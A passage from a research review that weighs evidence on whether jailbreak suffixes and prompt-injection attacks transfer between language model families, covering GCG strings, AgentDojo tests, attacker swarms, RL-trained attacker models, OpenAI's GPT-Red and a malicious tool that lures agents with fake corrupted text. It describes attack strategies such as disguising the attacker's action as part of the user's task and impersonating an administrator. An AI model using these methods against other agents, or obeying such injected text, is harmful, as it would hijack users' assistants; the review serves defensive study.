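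In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) ran far more searches, building 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four small models. Suffixes built on Llama 3.2, which is hard to attack, worked better on Qwen 2.5, which is easier to attack, than Qwen suffixes did on Llama. The team, which includes Zico Kolter from the 2023 study, calls transfer "empirically well-established" but found that it depends heavily on the model, the request and the suffix. This is closer to Meade and colleagues' position than the two titles suggest, since both groups think that some triggers transfer but disagree about how many.

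### The best of several triggers

That number is easy to lose when researchers run several searches and publish only the best result. Meade and colleagues showed how much difference this makes by repeating part of the 2023 study, in which Zou and colleagues attacked two source models directly. They ran three searches on each model, using the original way of judging success:

| Model attacked | Requests | Zou and colleagues | Best of three triggers, Meade and colleagues | Mean of the same three |
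|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Used in the search | 100% | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | New | 98% | 93.3% | 75.8% |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | Used in the search | 88% | 84.6% | 50.0% |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | New | 84% | 59.7% | 38.0% |

On the requests used in the search, the replication's best trigger for Llama2-7B-Chat nearly matched the original result, but the mean was far lower and the triggers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. These are direct attacks, but reporting only the best trigger can also mislead about transfer. If one trigger in five works well on a new model, the best of three will work well 49% of the time and the best of ten 89% of the time, even though a typical trigger fails.

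The best trigger's success rate indicates how well an attacker could do if she can try all her triggers on a chatbot, while the mean rate indicates how well she could do if she has to send a single email to a stranger's assistant. Researchers who report the best trigger should choose it on one set of requests and measure it on another, because a trigger can score highest by luck.

Meade and colleagues themselves used a best-of-several figure to compare how well triggers transferred to preference-trained and fine-tuned models. They built 63 triggers on 21 sets of source models and, for each target, reported results for the set that transferred best. This probably exaggerates how easily an attacker could break the fine-tuned models. But it makes the result for Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-beta more convincing, because even the most successful set had almost no effect on them.

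### Judges and controls

Subtracting the success rate without a trigger doesn't always correct for a judge's mistakes. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, unreadable suffixes may draw more false positives than other attacks do. If the model never truly complies, with or without the trigger, the apparent effect of the trigger is just the difference between the judge's two false positive rates (FPR):

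$$\text{FPR}_{\text{with trigger}}-\text{FPR}_{\text{without trigger}}$$

A judge might wrongly flag 2% of ordinary refusals but 12% of the odd replies that an unreadable suffix provokes, so a useless trigger would appear to raise the success rate by ten percentage points. Meade and colleagues print one such reply, in which a Starling model agreed to help when asked how to steal from a shop, then gave a guide to avoiding theft that began with advice to write a shopping list. The 2023 study would probably have counted this reply as a success, because it counted any reply that lacked certain stock phrases of refusal. Meade and colleagues used Llama-Guard, a model trained to detect harmful content, as their main judge.

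*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that better judges still make many mistakes. The researchers collected 6,642 replies that an automated judge had marked as harmful, from several kinds of attack including GCG, and people agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them. These were hard cases, because the selection left out all the obvious refusals. By contrast, Ball and colleagues found 98.65% agreement between their judge and people. False positives can't explain Meade and colleagues' main result, because they only make attacks look more successful.

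The comparison without a trigger also has to allow as many attempts as the attack does. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama2-7B-Chat 160 requests from an earlier study without any jailbreak, but generated 50 replies to each at a very random sampling setting. At least one reply was judged harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the earlier study had a success rate of 88% on the same model, with a slightly different judge.

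Without such a comparison, even a modest transfer rate is hard to interpret. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG suffixes succeeded 17% of the time on GPT-4 and 15.5% on GPT-3.5, against 9% on Llama-2, and cites this as a sign of weaknesses shared across architectures. But in the 2023 study, a plain instruction to agree succeeded 13% of the time on GPT-4. The two studies may have used different requests, but much of the 17% could be unrelated to the suffixes.

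### Stronger searches

The most serious challenge to Meade and colleagues is that they tested only one search method, GCG, on old models with at most 13 billion parameters. A better method might find triggers that GCG misses. In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) changed the search objective to suppress the model's refusal. They report transfer rates of 76% on GPT-4o, 48% on o1-preview and 66% on o3-mini, all from OpenAI, and 90% on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Even if judges' errors inflated these figures, they would be hard to reconcile with a claim that optimised triggers almost never transfer outside their model family.

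An earlier workshop version, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, goes further and describes GCG suffixes as "inherently universal and transferable", even when the search uses one model and one request. This claim and the apparently conflicting findings of Meade and colleagues could both be right if a few suffixes transfer very well and most don't. The abstract illustrates its claim with the best suffix, whereas Meade and colleagues mostly measured the average one.

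*SlotGCG* (2026) also reports successful transfer, using a search that chooses where in the request to insert the tokens as well as which tokens to use. Triggers built only on Vicuna-7B transferred to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro about as well as the 2023 suffixes had to the models of that time. Google developed Gemini, so Vicuna's link to ChatGPT can't easily explain that result. The evidence therefore supports the view better for typical triggers from ordinary searches than for the best triggers from any search.

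### Access to the target

If most triggers stay within a family, an attacker needs access to her target or a closely related model. Gupta and colleagues knew of no method that could produce universal jailbreaks for large frontier models through black-box access alone, so they thought an attacker would have to rely on transfer from open models. Without that transfer, keeping weights secret would offer real protection, because the attacker would have to experiment on the company's own service, where the company can limit her queries or close her account. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because harmful requests often led to account suspensions. Someone testing an email injection might attract less attention, since an instruction to forward a message looks ordinary.

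Companies that build on open models get little of this protection, because anyone can download the model or a related one. In the checkpoint experiment, an attacker with the target's weights raised the suffix's success rate on new examples to 78.3% with only five more search steps on ten examples. A popular closed family also remains a large target for criminals who don't care whom they attack.

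## The view that attacks built for each target are the greater danger

An attacker who can experiment on her target doesn't need a trigger that works on other models. She can write an attack, see how it fails and revise it. Some researchers think such attacks endanger agents more than any text that transfers between models. They can accept Meade and colleagues' finding that most optimised triggers work on few models without being much reassured by it. If a trigger fails on a new model, the attacker only has to write another, and AI models can now do that for her.

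In the earlier cost comparison, each success cost $400 with an email written for one person and $1 with an email sent to 100,000 assistants. Most of the $400 would pay for a skilled person's time. If a model could do that work and cut the cost to $4, the attacker could still choose her victim. All these figures are invented, but the view depends on the real cost of targeted attacks falling in this way.

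### Strings, templates, strategies and attackers

Most of the experiments described so far moved a fixed text from one model to another. At least four different things can carry over.

A string is an exact text, such as the suffixes that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. A template is fixed wording with a gap for the attacker's instruction, so the same sentences can ask one assistant to forward a file and another to unlock a door. A strategy is an idea that someone still has to put into words, such as making the attacker's action look like a step that the user's request requires. An attacker can also transfer, meaning that a person or a model learns to write attacks by practising on some models and then attacks a new one.

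Reusing a string takes no extra work, but the string fails if the new model doesn't react to that wording. Building an attack for each target takes more work, but it lets the attacker change the wording, the template or the whole strategy when one fails. A study that replays old attacks measures only whether those strings transfer, so a low success rate doesn't show that a model would resist new attacks from the people or programs that wrote the old ones.

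### A swarm that writes a new attack for each scenario

Newer models resist old attacks very well when researchers replay them. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that recent Gemini models fall for fewer than 1% of the attacks saved from Dziemian and colleagues' competition. The researchers tested whether an attacker that could write new text would do better.

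They generated 100 scenarios in which an agent uses tools for a user and one tool's reply contains the attacker's text. In one scenario, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the attacker uses the booking tool's reply to try to make the agent record some blood pressure readings with a different tool. The attack succeeds only if the agent's next step is to call the tool the attacker chose, with the right details.

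Most tests of this kind use harmful goals, such as stealing a password. A model may refuse to send a password to a stranger because it recognises theft, even if it has mistaken the attacker's instruction for the user's. Recording a blood pressure reading is harmless, so the test isolates whether the model can distinguish the user's instructions from an attacker's. This also makes the test harsher than many real attacks. The researchers respond that an attacker could combine harmless steps into something harmful. For example, listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they amount to ransomware.

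For each scenario, the attacking program ran eight teams of two agents, all using the same general-purpose model. Each agent could test 20 texts, for a total of at most 320 tries. After each try, the agent saw what the target had done and received a score, with partial credit if the target called the right tool with the wrong details. Agents could also share notes and look at other teams' best attempts. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the target resisted every try.

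| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust target, yet the strongest attacker broke it in 34 of 100 scenarios. The three open-weight models at the bottom of the table each resisted that attacker in only one scenario. By contrast, attackers running on the weaker Gemini Flash models almost never broke Gemini 4 Argon within 150 tries, so a developer who tested it only with those attackers would have concluded that it was almost perfectly robust.

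The researchers read the agents' logs and found that Gemini 4 Argon's agents converged on promising approaches sooner and were better at making the attacker's action look necessary for the user's task. Gemini 4 Argon also scores far higher than the other attackers on a software hacking benchmark, and the researchers suspect that skill at hacking and skill at these attacks go together. But the evidence for this link comes mostly from one model. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did about equally well as attackers, even though GLM-5.3 scored 54% on the hacking benchmark and Kimi K3 scored 32%.

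The Gemini models ran without the filters and other external defences that Google puts around them, both as targets and as attackers. The targets would probably be harder to break in a real product, and an outsider can't easily get an unfiltered Gemini 4 Argon to write attacks. She could download GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, which broke Gemini 4 Argon in about 3% of scenarios within 150 tries and the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in about 90%.

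In a smaller test with the defences left on, GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated agent tasks, and succeeded in six. The attacker had only 25 tries per scenario, and the scenarios differed from those in the larger test, so the low figure doesn't show how much the defences helped.

The study also provides good evidence that attack strategies transfer between models. Each team of agents began with a strategy from a collection the researchers had built by attacking an older version of Gemini. With this collection, agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash reduced the resistance of another copy of the same model from 91% to 73%. Gemini 4 Argon gained almost nothing from the collection, perhaps because it could generate the same strategies without it.

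But Gemini 4 Argon was a much more successful attacker when it could keep its own collection of strategies and add to it after each success. Gemini 3.8 Flash then resisted the attacks in only 5% of scenarios, compared with 35% when the attacker started each scenario with no strategies. The attack texts were new each time, but the ideas behind them worked on many tasks.

### Attackers that learn by practice

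The swarm ran on general-purpose models. Other researchers have used reinforcement learning to train models specifically to attack. The model tries many attacks, and the training makes the successful kinds more likely. Its owner can then use it on a target that was not part of its training.

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, trained a small Llama model to reword an attacker's instruction so that an agent would obey it. They used this method, RL-Hammer, to train several attackers, each against different targets. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, trained a small Qwen model against three OpenAI models in turn, ending with GPT-5.6-Terra. The Qwen model is called the curriculum attacker below because its targets became steadily harder.

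*David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) studies attacks made in conversation instead of hidden in data. Its attacker, Slingshot, has no tools, so it has to talk someone else's agent into misusing the tools that agent has. Slingshot learned to send a single short message that reads like a command, although the researchers had expected it to learn elaborate persuasion.

The table shows how often each attacker succeeded in a single attempt. The attackers had no practice on the models in the last column.

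| Attacker | Last or main practice target | Success there | Success on new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | GPT-4o | 98% | Meta-SecAlign-70B 70%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 56%, Claude 4 Sonnet 38%, GPT-5 1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0% |
| Slingshot | Qwen 2.5 32B | 67.0% | DeepSeek V3.1 57.8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 56.0%, Llama 4 Maverick 1.0%, GPT-5 Nano 0.3%, Claude 3 Haiku 0.0% |
| Curriculum attacker | GPT-5.6-Terra | 18.3% | DeepSeek V4 Flash 71.4%, Qwen 3.6 with an injection defence 49.0%, GPT-6-Luna 21.4%, Muse Spark 1.2 14.2%, GLM-5.3 Flash 7.7%, Gemini 3.6 Flash 6.6%, GPT-5.6-Sol 2.9% |

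An attacker's skill can clearly carry over to new models, but unevenly. GPT-5 is the best example. None of the RL-Hammer attackers trained against other models succeeded on it more than 1% of the time, and the one trained against GPT-5-mini never succeeded. An attacker trained against both GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 succeeded 72% of the time. Training against the target itself made nearly all the difference in this case, as the third view would predict.

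Training accounts for only part of Slingshot's 56% success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the same attacker without training already succeeded 28% or 41% of the time, depending on its instructions. On Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5 Nano and Claude 3 Haiku, the trained attacker did slightly worse than the untrained one. It succeeded less often on two other sizes of Qwen 2.5 (19% and 14%) than on DeepSeek and Gemini, even though it had trained against a model from the Qwen 2.5 family.

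The curriculum attacker gives the best evidence for transfer to current models. Before training, it almost never succeeded on any of them, so its later success almost certainly came from the training. When it could send ten different texts, it succeeded in 45% of cases on GPT-5.6-Terra and between 22% and 95% on the first six new models in the table. On GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in its family, it succeeded in 7%.

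These averages include the tasks it had trained on, though. On GPT-6-Luna, a model it had not trained against, a single attempt succeeded 48% of the time on tasks from the training set, which involved the code-hosting site GitHub. On shopping tasks, which were also new to it, the rate was only 2.4%.

Yin and colleagues then continued training the attacker against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, and the share of cases it broke within ten attempts rose from 36% to 82%. Much of the gain remained after Meta's next update, Muse Spark 1.3, on which the attacker with the extra training broke 74% of cases and the one without it broke 22%.

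A trained attacker model doesn't always transfer to new targets better than reused attack strings do. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) trained a small model separately for each task and reused the strings it produced. The paper compared strings built against GPT-5-nano with an RL-Hammer attacker trained against the same model. When the attacker's goal stayed the same and the user's banking request varied, the strings succeeded 45% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 23% for the RL-Hammer attacker. Both almost always failed on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

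In a second test with other kinds of task, the strings succeeded 56% of the time on the same Gemini model, and the attacker still never succeeded. The test had only eight pairs of tasks, so the jump from 2% to 56% may be due more to the tasks than to the strings. The Gemini agent completed the user's own request 7% of the time, compared with 50% without an attack, so many users would notice that something had gone wrong.

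The RL-Hammer attacker may have done poorly partly because such attackers tend to stop adapting. Wen and colleagues found that theirs often settled on the same opening and closing sentences, whatever the instruction between them. Someone could reuse those sentences as a template without running the trained attacker that wrote them.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI met the same problem when it trained a much larger attacker, described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). The attacker began as GPT-5.5 and learned by attacking a varied group of models that were learning to resist it. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. In early experiments with only one defending model, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. It learned to look for each defender's weaknesses when it trained against many of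 them.

The team checked this by training an early version of the attacker against nine fixed models, then trying the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer. An attacker that can find a different weakness in each model does not need one that they all share, so its success is little evidence either way about whether a shared weakness exists.

GPT-Red also did better than people. The researchers removed the human-written attacks from the scenarios in Dziemian and colleagues' competition and had models write new attacks against GPT-5.1. An ordinary GPT-5.5, with one attempt and no contact with the target, roughly matched the human competitors. It did considerably better when it could test drafts on GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red, with the same access, did best. The researchers name only OpenAI models as targets, so these results are better evidence about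 new tasks than about other companies' models.

They also tried GPT-Red on a working system, a vending machine that Andon Labs had installed in OpenAI's office. An agent ran the machine, setting prices, ordering stock and talking to customers. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It then made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The attack used false information to make its message appear to come from an administrator.

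OpenAI built GPT-Red to improve its own models and, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), will not release it. After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 partly on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-Red succeeded against it less than 4% of the time in the competition's scenarios. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI think even this rate overstates the risk, because their test left out the safeguards that surround the model in a product. But the curriculum attacker, which is tiny by comparison, succeeded in 45% of cases against GPT-5.6-Terra. The two results are compatible, since the scenarios differ and GPT-5.6 comes in several versions, but they suggest that a model's resistance to one strong attacker poorly predicts its resistance to another.

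Separate attackers have also found the same strategies. GPT-Red learned to plant text that imitates the target's private reasoning, and Ye and colleagues independently discovered that attack. The curriculum attacker learned to present the action it was trying to trigger as a required part of the user's task, and Gemini 4 Argon's agents favoured much the same approach. Strategies found by different attackers on different companies' models are unlikely to depend on the quirks of any one model.

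### What the attacker can observe

A supporter of the first view, that models share weaknesses, can reply that these experiments give the attacker help she would rarely have. The swarm attacked the same scenario up to 320 times, saw what the agent did after every try and earned partial credit for near misses. A stranger who emails someone's assistant usually can't see what it does, and she can't send 320 versions of the email without someone noticing. Stopping the swarm at 150 tries would have reduced its successes on Gemini 4 Argon from 34 scenarios to 13, so even a loose limit on attempts would help the defender.

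Training an attacker model takes far more attempts. RL-Hammer's training schedule implies roughly 100,000 queries, and Wen and colleagues concede that a provider might detect them and ban the account. Detection is less of an obstacle with open-weight models, which an attacker can run on her own machines.

She may also be able to practise without touching the victim's system. If she knows which product the victim uses, she can open her own account, send drafts to her own inbox and email the victim only when one works. GPT-Red practised in a similar way on the simulated vending machine, as did the attacker that OpenAI trained against its browser assistant. The victim then receives only one message, and to the provider her tests look like a customer's assistant reading unusual emails.

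But the practice system always differs somewhat from the real one. The victim may have different tools, ask for something else or use a newer model, and the email has to work anyway. Practice therefore reduces the attacker's need for transfer but does not remove it. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that a realistic attacker often has to prepare her text on substitute models and tasks. Several of the experiments also gave the attacker information that a stranger would not have. The curriculum attacker read the user's exact request before writing, and GPT-Red usually saw the user's latest message.

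The curriculum attacker's results support both views. After practising only on OpenAI's models, it wrote texts that worked on models from Meta, Google and DeepSeek without querying them, which is hard to explain unless those models share weaknesses. It also more than doubled its success on Muse Spark 1.2 once it could practise on that model. An attacker who can practise on the victim's product needs shared weaknesses much less than one who gets a single blind attempt and has to rely on them.

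## Do optimised strings cross from one model family to another?

Most of the evidence on optimised strings comes from jailbreaks. In experiments on agents, one study found that the strings almost never cross from one model family to another, but another reports high success rates on models from several companies.

### Strings built on a small Qwen model

Hofer and colleagues ran the most direct test, using AgentDojo. Its simulated agents work in four domains: office tasks, banking, travel and team chat. After each run, software checks whether the attacker's action happened. The researchers took five user requests and four attacker goals from each domain and paired every request with every goal in the same domain, which gave 80 pairs.

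They used GCG on Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, to find tokens to put before and after a plain statement of the attacker's goal. Some strings only had to work for one pair. The universal strings had to work with any goal, and came from a search over 18 pairs in three of the domains. The researchers then tried the strings, unchanged, on seven other models:

| Model | Strings for one pair | Universal strings |
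|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% each | under 2% each |

The transfer test used only 20 of the 80 pairs, which the researchers selected because strings for them had succeeded at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B. On all 80 pairs, the universal strings succeeded on that model 24.1% of the time, about half the rate in the table. The selection makes the near-zero rates on GPT-5 and Claude more convincing, but an attacker who hadn't tested her strings first would probably do worse than the table suggests. The selection may also exaggerate the drop from Qwen3-4B to the larger Qwen models, because some pairs probably qualified through lucky results on Qwen3-4B that wouldn't carry over to another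 model.

GPT-5 is hard to attack by any route. The best attack that Hofer and colleagues developed directly against it succeeded only 4.7% of the time, so the near-zero rates don't prove that the strings failed because GPT-5 belongs to a different family. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a better test. An attacker model that Wen and colleagues trained mainly on GPT-4o succeeded against it 56% of the time, so a rate of 7.7% suggests that the Qwen strings became much less effective. A small open model from another family would have been better still, but the researchers did not include Gemma3-4B, which they attacked elsewhere in the study, among the seven.

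The results for universal strings also come from only four runs of the search, so a single string that worked 31% of the time on Gemini could account for the whole 7.7%. The strings for single pairs are better evidence because there were up to 80 of them. They also succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude.

A better search might find more effective strings. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient-guided choices with random ones, the strings did at least as well on Qwen3-4B (about 33% with random choices against 25% with gradients, in two domains), so the gradients contributed little. All the strings also came from one source model, whereas Zou and colleagues had used up to four in 2023. Hofer and colleagues acknowledge that searching over several models might improve transfer between families.

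### Triggers that work on many tasks but one model

The same study shows that universality can depend on the model. Hofer and colleagues had GPT-5 write readable text that could be wrapped around any attacker goal, and revise it after each test. They ran this search separately against Qwen3-4B and GPT-5 and left travel tasks out of both searches. On Qwen3-4B, the text worked almost as well on travel tasks as on tasks from the search. On GPT-5, it still worked on new combinations of tasks within the other three domains but never worked on travel tasks.

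The researchers' reading of the successful attacks suggests a reason. Qwen3-4B often obeyed generic claims of authority, which can be used in any task. GPT-5 tended to ignore these and carry on with the user's request. It was more likely to obey text that looked like part of the task, such as payment details on a bill. An attacker can't easily reuse such text when the agent is booking a hotel.

In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) found triggers that worked across many user requests on one model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model ran a browser agent that reads a text version of each web page, so anyone who controls part of the page's code can hide a string in it. For each of five real websites, the researchers used GCG to find a string that would make the agent take one chosen action, such as clicking an advertisement, whatever the user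 had asked for. They optimised each string on 25 user requests and tested it on 200. The lowest success rate on any site was 83%.

Another string, built on eight login pages and meant to work across websites, made the agent leak the username or password on six of eleven new pages, and both on three of them.

The strings for the five websites failed when Johnson and colleagues tried them on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 both come from Meta, so sharing a family doesn't guarantee transfer either. But the researchers give no success rates for Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B, and don't say whether either could run the browser agent without an attack. If a model couldn't produce valid click commands at all, the attack would have failed for that reason alone.

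Liang, Li and Yu (2024), in *Universal and Context-Independent Triggers for Precise Control of LLM Outputs*, looked for a more universal trigger, one that would make a model output any text the attacker chose. The attacker puts that text between two fixed halves, which work roughly like an instruction to ignore everything else and copy the middle part.

The researchers, from the Chinese company Tencent, searched for the trigger using 5,000 ordinary instructions. They inserted it at random points in the user's text and asked for outputs that were wrong, irrelevant or taken from another conversation. They converted half of the examples to JSON, a strict format that agents often have to use for tool calls. Someone with no skill at writing attacks could therefore use this kind of trigger to dictate tool calls in many applications running on the same model.

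Liang and colleagues built separate triggers for Qwen-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and tested transfer only to other models in the same series. Their work is evidence that a trigger can be universal on one model, but it does not show whether such a trigger could transfer to another family.

### Images for agents that read the screen

Some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots, which lets an attacker use images instead of text. In *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who uploads a slightly altered picture to a shopping, music or social media site, aiming to send any agent that sees it to an address the attacker chose. The attacker can't control where the picture appears or what surrounds it, so the researchers generated thousands of realistic pages and optimised the picture to work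 in varied positions.

Two of the four models tested, OS-Atlas and UI-TARS, are versions of Qwen2-VL-7B that other developers fine-tuned to operate screens. On one website, pictures built on Qwen2-VL-7B succeeded 14.1% of the time on OS-Atlas, and pictures built on OS-Atlas succeeded 19.2% of the time on Qwen2-VL-7B. Direct attacks, averaged over six websites, succeeded 32.6% of the time on OS-Atlas and 16.6% on Qwen2-VL-7B. An attacker who builds a picture on a popular open model may therefore also succeed against other companies' products that started from that model.

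The fourth model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, has a different design and different training data. No picture transferred between it and the other three models in either direction, on any of the three websites in the transfer test. LLaVA was the easiest of the four to attack directly, with an average success rate of 50.1%, so general robustness can't explain why the pictures failed on it, though it might explain why text strings failed on GPT-5. The LLaVA result is therefore better evidence of a real boundary between families, but only for images and for small, older models.

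Zhang and colleagues also counted an attack as successful only if the agent output the attacker's command exactly. The pictures may have disrupted LLaVA without controlling it. Attacks on image classifiers also transferred less easily when they had to cause a specific mistake rather than any mistake.

### A malicious tool that works on many models

The main evidence on the other side comes from *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which the attacker publishes a tool. Many agents connect to other people's tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, and the model reads every tool's description before choosing one. In the main version of the attack, the attacker describes the tool as one that repairs corrupted text. She also plants a string that looks like corrupted text where an agent is likely to find it, such as a Wikipedia page. When an ordinary search tool returns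 that page, the agent sees the apparent damage and calls the attacker's tool to repair it.

In a second version, the tool is described as resolving contradictions between sources. Its description includes the optimised string, disguised as the name of a technical method, and the attack is meant to take effect when the agent finds conflicting information.

Zhou and colleagues optimised the strings because ordinary ones often failed, especially late in a long task. In one test, Qwen-2.5-7B never called the malicious tool, but it did so about 90% of the time when the researchers started its reasoning with a few words about corrupted text. Words on an unrelated subject didn't have this effect consistently. The researchers therefore searched for strings that would make the model bring up corrupted text itself. They found a separate string for each of many points in a task, then combined these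 into a single trigger.

They tested the attack in seven scenarios, such as researching a topic on Wikipedia or planning a route, and built a separate trigger for each. The trigger appeared at a different step in each run, with 52 runs per model in total. The table shows how often triggers built on Qwen-2.5-7B made each model call the malicious tool. The last column gives the best result among five older attacks, none of which used optimised strings.

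| Target | String planted in data | String in the tool's description | Best older attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B (source) | 75% | 79% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 67% | 62% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 62% | 42% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 33% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71% | 25% | 15% |
| GLM-4.7 | 60% | 25% | 4% |
| Qwen-3-Max | 85% | 15% | 27% |

Zhou and colleagues report that the planted strings also worked on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, whether the source model was Qwen or Llama. Both targets are newer than any model in the AgentDojo transfer test, so the age of the models can't explain why the two studies got conflicting results.

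### What could explain the conflict

The studies differ in several other ways:

| | Strings in AgentDojo | Malicious tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Where the attacker's text sits** | In data that a tool returns, such as an email | In a tool's description, and in one version also in returned data |
| **What counts as success** | The attacker's action takes place, with the right details | The agent calls the attacker's tool at the step where the trigger appears |
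| **Readability** | Unreadable tokens around a plain order | A fluent description and a string that looks like damaged data or a technical name |
| **Link to the user's task** | Usually none | The tool seems to help complete it |
| **Tools available** | A domain's own tools, such as email, calendar and file storage | Two or three |
| **Range of each universal trigger** | Several domains | Similar tasks in one scenario |

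The different definitions of success probably explain only a small part of the gap. In AgentDojo, Hofer and colleagues also had a model judge whether an agent had started to follow the readable attacks. On GPT-5, only 29% of the attacks that this judge counted as successful achieved the attacker's goal. If the same ratio held for the optimised strings, counting every apparent start as a success would raise a 2% rate to about 7%, still far below most of the rates for the malicious tool.

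The readable description is a more likely explanation. It gives the agent a sensible reason to call the tool, and Hofer and colleagues found that GPT-5 was more likely to obey attacks that seemed to help with the user's task. A model from any family can understand an offer to repair damaged text. If that offer explains most of the attack's success, then the attack that transferred between families was mainly a plain-language one, and the optimised string may have contributed little.

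Testing whether optimisation transfers requires comparing the optimised string with an ordinary string in a similar tool. Zhou and colleagues did this in the seven scenarios but report the comparison only for the two source models. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the ordinary version succeeded in 4 of 52 runs and the optimised string in 39, so optimisation helped greatly on the source model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the ordinary version succeeded in 38 runs, while triggers optimised on Qwen succeeded in 33 or 35, depending on the version. That difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that optimising on Qwen helped on Llama.

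Claude, GPT-5.5 and the other commercial models might resemble Qwen-2.5-7B, in which case the strings do cross families, or they might resemble Llama. The success rate on Qwen-3-Max hints that the description matters more than the string, since a string that depended on the peculiarities of its source model would be unlikely to work better on a much larger one. The low rates for the five older attacks suggest that the string does matter, because they show that these models don't call every suspicious tool. But none of those attacks included an offer to repair corrupted text, so they can't separate the effect of the offer from the effect of the string.

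Triggers built on Qwen worked better on Llama than Llama triggers did on Qwen. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models which are harder to attack produce more general triggers. But Llama may instead be the easier target, given its weakness to the ordinary version.

The number of tools could also matter. In one Wikipedia scenario, a trigger built for an agent with three tools succeeded on its source model in 67% of runs when the agent had four or five tools, 33% with eight and none with twenty. When the researchers included larger sets of tools in the search for a trigger, the rate with twenty tools rose to 67%. They did only six runs for each number of tools, and did not test whether the triggers would still transfer to other models when the agent had twenty.

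A weak search may also explain the result. Before the test pairs were selected, the universal AgentDojo strings worked on their source only 24% of the time, compared with 75% for the planted strings. Better strings might have crossed families more often, as Huang and colleagues found with jailbreaks.

Hofer and colleagues did not put their strings in a tool's description, and Zhou and colleagues did not try to make an agent misuse tools that the user already trusted. The two studies had no target model in common. On present evidence, optimised strings that come with an unrelated order rarely cross between families, as Meade and colleagues found for most jailbreak triggers. The malicious tool's success shows that some attacks containing optimised strings do cross, but it does not show that the optimisation is the reason.

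### An experiment that would settle it

The most useful experiment would keep the malicious tool, its description and the planted message the same, and change only the string. One version would use the optimised string and another would use the same tokens in a random order. The difference in attack success rates on a new model would measure what the optimisation contributes:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{optimised}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{shuffled}}$$

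Researchers would need to measure transfer to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and at least one easily attacked open model from a family that supplied none of the source models. Without the open model, they couldn't tell whether strings failed because they don't cross between families or because commercial models are harder to attack in general. They should also run dozens of searches on each source model and report the average result, because a few strings may transfer far better than the rest.

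The experiment would need many more than 52 runs per version. With 52, it would reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more. Detecting a difference between 60% and 50% would take nearly 400 runs per version.

If the shuffled string worked about as well as the optimised one on GPT-5.5, the description would be responsible for the transfer, and the apparent conflict with the AgentDojo results would largely disappear. If the optimised string worked much better, researchers could use the same search to build strings for AgentDojo emails, with no malicious tool present. If these new strings worked on GPT-5.5, that would show that the earlier ones failed because the search was too weak. Failure would suggest that an optimised string can cross families only when the agent also has the attacker's tool, which would limit the danger to agents that accept tools from strangers.

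## Do plain-language attacks cross from one model family to another?

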